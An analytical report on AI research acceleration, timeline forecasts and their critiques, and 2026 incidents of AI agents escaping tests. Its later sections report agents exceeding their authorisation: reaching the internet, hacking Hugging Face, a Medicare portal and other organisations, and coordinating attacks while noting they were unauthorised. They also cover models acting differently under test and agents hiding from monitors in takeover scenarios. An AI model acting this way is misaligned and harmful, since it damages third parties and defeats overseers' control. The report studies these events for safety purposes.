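| Measure | Result with AI |
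|---|---|
| Developers' speed in METR's randomised trial, early 2025 | about 20% slower |
| Developers' speed in METR's later estimate | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Staff's own estimate of their output, Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Code merged per person, Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Researchers' output in the same quarter, as Kwa estimates it | 2.5 times |
| Pace of research in the same quarter, using Greenblatt's formula | 1.7 times |

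Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things. The last three rows describe the same company over the same three months and are consistent with one another. The gap between the trials and the staff poll is harder to explain. Better models and different kinds of work account for some of it, but the 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

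### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work is at or above AL3, the level where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction, and none is at AL5.

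This index, which Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages, measures how people and AI divide the work. It doesn't directly measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and gave no other help, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower because people have to check its work.

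OpenAI makes a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says that, by its own measurements, it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such an intern could do a large share of the work without being able to replace the people in charge, which fits the evidence from Anthropic and METR.

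### Has AI made progress itself faster?

Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling in the pace of the company's progress as a warning line. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short" of this and mostly came from faster engineering. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it still reported no sustained doubling. METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with five tasks and ten working days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

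By then METR had begun an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data, which it reported on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included unreleased models that are better than any the public can use.

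METR was confident that the growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration, because that growth hadn't sped up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, along with its wider range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times.

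The 80% figure is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR also said it had seen no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This would be important evidence against the argument from Amdahl's law, but that analysis isn't public either. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

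In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would support the view that Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its usual rate. The unreleased models make that view much harder to defend. But they don't show that AI is improving equally fast at everything, since benchmarks mostly test work that is easy to score. The finding that no AI-designed test was useful came only two weeks later.

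Staff estimates have risen much faster than the measured pace. METR's informal polls found that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Some of this increase may be real but too recent to affect an average for the whole year. But people who misjudged a 20% change in 2025 may be even less reliable when they have to imagine working without tools they now use all day.

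A rough calculation from METR's result puts progress close to the schedule in *AI 2027*, though Mowshowitz thinks the result puts it several months ahead. The scenario's research progress multiplier applies only to algorithms, and reaches 3 in January 2027. Suppose algorithms and computing power each used to supply half of AI progress, and computing power is still growing at the same rate. For overall progress to go 1.9 times as fast, algorithms would have to improve 2.8 times as fast, or about 2.4 times if only AI's share of the speed-up counts. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would put the figure for algorithms anywhere from 1.6 to 5, so Anthropic could be well behind the scenario or well ahead of it.

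## How likely do forecasters think short timelines are?

METR's report on Anthropic changed some forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now expected a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace even the best human research team, during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Early in the year, Kokotajlo, a co-author, had put the chance of that happening by 2028 at 27%.

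Most other forecasts are later. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gave dates of 2028 and 2032 for two kinds of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, published the most distant dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

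| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% for 2027 | November 2026 | None stated |
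| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 | None |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 | None |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | 2026 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
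| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

Metaculus's two dates are four years apart, and the questions differ mainly in their definitions. The stricter one also requires physical skill, such as assembling a model car. The gap between definitions was far larger in a 2023 survey of AI academics cited in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), where the median date for AGI was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another. The academics' answers also depended heavily on whether they were asked for the probability of AGI by a given year or the year by which AGI had a given probability.

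Definitions matter less to someone who expects a fast takeoff, because the milestones then come close together. Lifland and his co-authors think AI that can do all white-collar work might follow within months of AI that can take over AI research. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could agree with them about when AI will be able to take over AI research, but expect AI that can do all white-collar work ten years after that.

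Different definitions don't explain most of the largest gap in the table, though. The institute's experts were dating AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional. The AI Futures authors were dating AI that at least matches top experts, which sounds like a higher bar, yet they think there is a substantial chance of reaching it more than 20 years earlier. The institute does require success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one hard-to-automate job could delay its milestone, whereas the AI Futures wording, "virtually all", allows exceptions. That might explain a few years of the difference, but probably not two decades.

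The conditions on the two forecasts don't explain the gap between them either, because removing both conditions would move both forecasts later and wouldn't necessarily bring them closer together. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If half of that probability falls by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. The AI Futures forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027, a 60% forecast for that year would fall to 42%.

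Some of the gap may be due to timing, because the institute ran its survey six months before METR's report. Even in August, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was the end of 2028, and Lifland's was around 2030. If people who follow the subject full time could change their forecasts that much in three months, some of the institute's experts might now give earlier dates too.

### The first model and its critics

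AI Futures has changed its forecast dates several times, making them sometimes earlier and sometimes later. When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". But AI Futures also published a numerical model to show that such an early date was plausible, and the model drew more criticism than the scenario.

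The most detailed criticism came in mid-2025 from a computational physicist who writes online as titotal. One of the model's two methods started from METR's time horizon and projected it forward until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author thought six weeks would be enough. The method then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research. The two forecasters gave roughly 40% probability each to exponential growth in the horizon and to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

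Titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

$$5+4.5+4.05+\dots=\frac{5}{1-0.9}=50\text{ months}$$

so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. This happens whether it starts at an hour or a second. A forecaster who chooses such a curve has therefore largely settled the latest possible date before looking at how capable today's models are.

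METR's data couldn't show which curve was right. Titotal drew two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that both fitted the data closely, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a few months. Titotal also objected that the written explanation misdescribed parts of the code, and that every simulation started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes although METR's own estimate was quite uncertain.

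Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He accepted some of its points and revised the model and its write-up, but still disagreed about method. The AI Futures Project has since defended superexponential growth by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but not to expect the bend in 2027 rather than 2047.

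In December 2025 the authors replaced the model, and their median date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than before. They attributed the change mainly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and only partly to new evidence. The forecast still depended heavily on how time horizons were assumed to grow. When one reader set them to grow exponentially with training resources, the model gave 2042 as the arrival date for the automated coder.

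Lifland never fully trusted these results. The original model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws he hadn't found. He similarly moved the new model's median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid 2032. His 80% interval ran from mid 2027 to 2085, so he still gave a 10% chance of arrival within about 18 months.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
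|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last two rows are for a harder milestone than the two above them, so the dates understate how much the authors' views changed during 2026.

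AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons for the earlier dates forecast in April. METR's new tasks showed faster growth, new models stayed on the fast trend, and coding agents had become far more useful and popular. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

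### Forecasting from coding uplift

Nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so their simple model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is $u$ today, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of $U$, and the amount above 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

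$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows what happens if one of his estimates is wrong.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait | Automated coder arrives |
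|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 12 months | 51 months | November 2030 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The 1.04 is the bottom of METR's range from its later developer study, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The 4 is what Anthropic's staff reported. These estimates of how useful AI is today differ widely, but the dates they produce are less than three years apart because exponential growth soon makes up for a low start. Someone who thinks AI barely helps programmers could still expect an automated coder by 2030 if they accept the growth rate.

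The evidence for the growth rate is weaker. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the authors adjusted the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower.

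The surveys were also hard to compare. The 1.25 figure was the median answer from people chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the figure of 4 was an average from a later survey. Small errors matter when uplift is close to 1. If the first group's median had been 1.5, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 2.7 months instead of 2. The AI Futures Project replies that staff may well exaggerate, but that this would distort the growth rate only if they exaggerated more in the later survey.

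The full model also lets uplift grow faster as AI nears full automation, and allows for changes in computing power and for AI's own contribution to research. The authors also made separate forecasts from METR's time horizon and from the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date.

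This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since one person chose the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift estimates. With Halstead's inputs, the full model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because he thought the forecast was overconfident.

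In August the authors also clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that they were allowing for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none. Their older medians may therefore not be strictly comparable with the newer ones.

### Why the dates jumped in November

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, which would mean progress there was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

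Lifland and colleagues projected this forward in several ways. One used research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Extending its recent growth in a straight line put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty. Anthropic's figures for the share of work that AI leads pointed to late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own productivity pointed to mid 2028. None of these three projections includes any further acceleration from automation.

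The authors also ran their full model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because growing from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November was slower than the growth in most of the runs they had kept.

Filtering a model's runs like this is reasonable if the model's structure is sound and the authors only chose some inputs badly. But the surviving runs come from a part of the model that Kokotajlo had considered very unlikely three months earlier. If the structure is wrong, those runs may predict 2027 no better than the discarded ones. The authors looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion. They said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made mistakes, but thought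 these were very unlikely to change the main result.

A surprising measurement is also more likely than usual to be wrong. The low end of METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution was about 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so his forecast could still be right. The projections can't settle this, because nearly all rely on data from Anthropic.

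Even so, other well-informed people have become more worried. Lifland fears that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, whose best-known account of catastrophe is gradual, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Both describe what might happen, not what they think is most likely by a given date.

Mowshowitz thinks many people are belatedly accepting what AI companies had already told them. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. But he thinks some people have overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. His view seems more reasonable than a confident forecast for a single year, because so much depends on one investigation whose most important evidence is secret.

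### How closely has reality followed *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project also grades the predictions in *AI 2027* against events. It judged that the world had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario in 2025, and calculated in April that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if that pace continued. By August its estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid 2027.

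Some of that improvement may come from changes in the grading. Between the two assessments, the authors dropped their older predictions about benchmarks and computing power and started separately estimating how much AI helps research inside and outside the companies. The grades also combine very different kinds of predictions. The worst error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves.

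The scenario's politics have held up less well than its early account of coding. According to the AI Futures Project, China doesn't appear to have merged its AI projects or made a huge effort to obtain chips, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026, though the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, close to the six months in the scenario. The fictional company OpenBrain also has better security by this point than the real companies do. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI can protect themselves even against their own AI agents.

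In November the authors reported that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, AI's contribution to research had lagged far behind their other measures. By then they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which made actual progress look further behind. The swing over those three months probably reflects both a real change and the difficulty of measuring AI's contribution.

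### Have other forecasters been too cautious?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a reason to think the median forecast should be earlier, but it doesn't directly test the 2050 date, since AI could keep beating expectations on benchmarks and still struggle in some occupations.

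Even specialists in these trends have been too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, though she didn't take the new estimate literally.

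Ramez Naam, by contrast, thinks the forecasts overestimate AI's progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Naam finds that the real tasks AI can complete on its own are much shorter than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of real task that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict, and Naam says the gap is widening every month.

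Naam's evidence bears more directly than any benchmark on whether AI can do the job, which is what the forecasts are about. But he uses little data from Anthropic, because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while the November forecasts depend mostly on Anthropic. Its models may be further ahead than OpenAI's. AI could also speed up research a great deal while people still break the work into short tasks, in which case Naam could be right about task length and METR about the pace. A superhuman AI researcher would have to manage long tasks too, so slow growth in the length of tasks AI can manage would be a good reason to expect one later than 2027.

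## Would people notice and respond in time?

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027, and the last plausible chance of human control comes in December. That leaves people about three months to notice the problem, agree on what it is and act. *AI 2027* relies on guesses about how quickly companies and governments would react. There is now some evidence of how long reactions take, because in 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into real organisations during tests and training.

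### How long the incidents stayed hidden

The largest attack hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet and by July 12 had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its agents. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

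A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response day by day from emails the Australian government later released. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The table also includes a September escape that California describes in a lawsuit, covered by Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

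| Event in 2026 | Discovery by the company | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Alert on July 19, link to the attack on July 20 | Public on July 21 | OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the main model and delayed training runs |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | Email to the Australian agency on September 10 | The agency took the portal offline on September 15 |
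| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | July 23–24 | Victims from July 27, public on July 30 | Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23 |
| OpenAI agent escapes during training, September 20 | By September 25 | Public by September 25 | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most advanced models |

The length of a delay depends on when the count starts. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had disclosed the Hugging Face attack "the very next day". That is right counting from when OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. But the disclosure came ten days after the main attack began, and eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet without permission, on May 26.

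One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. When agents caused an outage on July 4, the leaders handling it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating with one another. They had the affected system rebuilt and restarted the tests on July 8. The agents were back on the internet the same day. California also alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, which OpenAI mistook for normal test activity.

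SBS News counted 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email reporting it. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. It told ITPro that it spent those four weeks "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). The Australian agency took less than six days to confirm the weakness and shut the portal, although the email went to a public inbox and nobody read it for about 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

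Google was also slow to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google disclosed this nearly two months later, and only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for a comment.

These delays appear to be typical. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold counted 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, which is long enough for ten years of algorithmic progress at Agent-4's pace.

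Manifold's count leaves out incidents that never became public, so the true median is probably longer. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had disclosed 27 of those cases. If so, most of these incidents were still not public when the state sued on November 16. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had notified the affected organisations, and that every major AI lab had found the same problem.

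### How fast the dangerous abilities are growing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability partly with a simulated attack on a network. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that progress on its cyber tasks was above the earlier trend. By December, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* had linked to a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had beaten the British government's hardest cyber test in five hours.

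Success in a simulation doesn't prove that a model could beat a real company's defences. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence, since the agents took about a day to get from a first foothold on the company's servers to control of several clusters. But Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The organisations that Claude broke into were less prepared. Claude needed only basic techniques, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected anything.

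The evidence on biology is more reassuring, though older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI gave novices no significant benefit. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, and its result applies only to the models tested. METR's longest measured time horizon on software tasks more than tripled in the six months after GPT-5's release. Software tasks may be a poor guide to laboratory work, which depends on practical skill and slow experiments, but the trial can't show how much newer models would help a novice.

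The trial also tested a different danger from the one in *AI 2027*. It measured whether AI makes an unskilled person more capable, whereas Consensus-1 develops its own weapons and has robots to make them. Evidence that chatbots didn't help novices in 2025 is a reason to lower estimates of near-term misuse risk, but we can learn little from it about what a superintelligence could do.

Seventy days is a long time at the current rate of progress. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about half in 70 days. A safety team that learned of an incident after the median delay would be studying a model that its developer had probably already improved on. Still, that gap is more manageable than one of ten years of progress. Reporting delays that would be fatal during a fast takeoff might be harmful but survivable before one, or during a takeoff lasting several years.

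### How long law takes

Most of the laws that apply to these incidents are new or not yet in force.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Now | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents without undue delay |
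| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Reports within 72 hours, and later audits |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 | Safety duties for AI in sensitive areas such as recruitment |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems will take effect more than six and a half years after that. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow about eightfold in the last of those years. If Lifland and his co-authors are right, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive before the Illinois audits and perhaps before the European duties. But if the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates are right, governments will have about two decades to revise all these laws.

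A short reporting deadline also has limited effect, because it starts to run only when a company discovers the incident. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by August 15 instead of September 10, but the breach would still have gone unreported for about eight weeks. The rule would have made no difference to Anthropic, which, within three days of identifying the incidents, told the victims it could reach.

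The American state laws wouldn't clearly have covered any of these cases either. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident, and that New York and Illinois use essentially the same one. They also doubt that American hacking law applies, since it requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access. European law is less clear. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think even that attack is a doubtful case, because it didn't kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure.

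Governments can move faster when they don't need a new law. On October 16, less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure, three American agencies recommended ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover any significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks its operator's controls, as well as near-misses. That is broad enough to include much of what OpenAI's agents did in May and June, before they attacked anyone else.

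California sued four months after OpenAI's disclosure, relying on existing public nuisance and unfair competition law. The EU happened to gain the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on August 2, less than two weeks after the disclosure, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But the Commission didn't contact OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents until October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A process that takes five or six months to begin could influence how companies behave before a takeoff, but it couldn't stop one that was already under way.

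### Do the responses show that people would cope?

These incidents can be read hopefully. None is known to have caused lasting damage. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack didn't affect its customers' data, and it found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records in Australia. Once the companies understood what had happened, they stopped the tests within hours or days, and OpenAI held back training runs. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and others treated it as one. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Australia now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

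Anthropic's review also suggests that much of the delay was avoidable. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents by the day after it started. They had gone unnoticed since April because nobody had looked closely enough. Companies could find future incidents far sooner by checking their agents continuously. OpenAI has put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside evaluators will get "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems.

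OpenAI has also introduced a process for reporting incidents, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). According to an email in the Australian documents, the company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. That would be much faster than Manifold's median of 70 days, provided the company recognises the incident.

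The response looks less encouraging if we focus on what happened before the companies were sure. OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. If California is right about the June 27 alert, someone looked at a sign of trouble, found an innocent explanation and let the tests continue. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* makes the same mistake with Agent-4, with much more at stake.

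By July 20, OpenAI knew about an attack on a named company that had already complained in public. Stopping the tests was an easy decision by then, and it hurt the company much less than giving up its best model would have with a rival two months behind. The quick responses in the table therefore show that companies act when the evidence is clear and a temporary stop does little harm to their business. They don't show what a company would do with suspicious but inconclusive evidence about a system it depended on. Even the September pause was short, lasting five days according to California's allegations.

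On balance, the record supports the scenarios' assumption about outsiders more than their assumption about the companies. Governments learned of most incidents late, from the companies themselves, and no binding rule has yet changed an incident's outcome. The companies could react within days, so the outcome of a fast takeoff would depend almost entirely on whether their staff noticed the problem and were willing to act on it. In a takeoff lasting several years, courts and regulators would also have time to influence the outcome.

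### What a breakout in testing can show about a takeover

None of these agents was trying to take over anything. Anthropic saw no sign that any model in its incidents was pursuing its own goal. It had incorrectly told Claude that the tests had no internet access, so for most of each run Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a very hard hacking test and went looking for the answers. Most already had the right answer but carried on attacking, with no gain in score, because they wrongly assumed the grader would also check how they had found it.

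The Hugging Face attack weakens one reason for doubting takeover scenarios, which is that copies of an AI might not cooperate unless told to. According to California's lawsuit, about 1,200 agents were on an improvised message board, and nearly 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to gain access that might be useful to the group. A few noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued. The agents were also disorganised and got in one another's way, so the episode is evidence of spontaneous cooperation but not of a long-term plan.

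We can't tell from this how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the companies had asked the models to hack and had removed safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. But the Medicare breach happened during a research task, so the problem isn't confined to agents told to attack something.

Anthropic was somewhat encouraged by a comparison of its three models. The oldest, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. The newest stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three models in three different situations are too few to establish a trend. Models can also recognise artificial tests and change their behaviour. OpenAI gave this in December as one reason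 why passing a safety test doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. The effect doesn't always make models look safer than they are, though. OpenAI found that models that reason more about how they are being graded obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

These agents were also fairly easy to catch. They crashed a server, left messages for one another and described what they were doing in readable reasoning, which investigators later relied on heavily. Agent-4 has none of these weaknesses. If companies took weeks to notice agents that were barely hiding, they would probably take longer to notice one that hid carefully, unless their monitoring improved faster than the AI did.

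The lack of any known case of patient, well-hidden misbehaviour is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because we would expect to hear mostly about clumsy agents whether or not more careful ones existed. Better evidence would come from planting hidden misbehaviour in a model and measuring how long a company's own monitors took to find it.

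## Why might an unlikely early scenario deserve more effort than its probability suggests?

How much safety work should assume that transformative AI will arrive early depends on both the probability of early arrival and leverage, the expected good that a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. If an hour of work did five times as much good in the early case, because so few people had time to work on it, the early case would deserve slightly more attention than the late one despite being a quarter as likely.

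### Which work to do first

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Toby Ord discussed when to work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see a threat more clearly as it gets closer, so they waste less effort if they work on it later. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may find out that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

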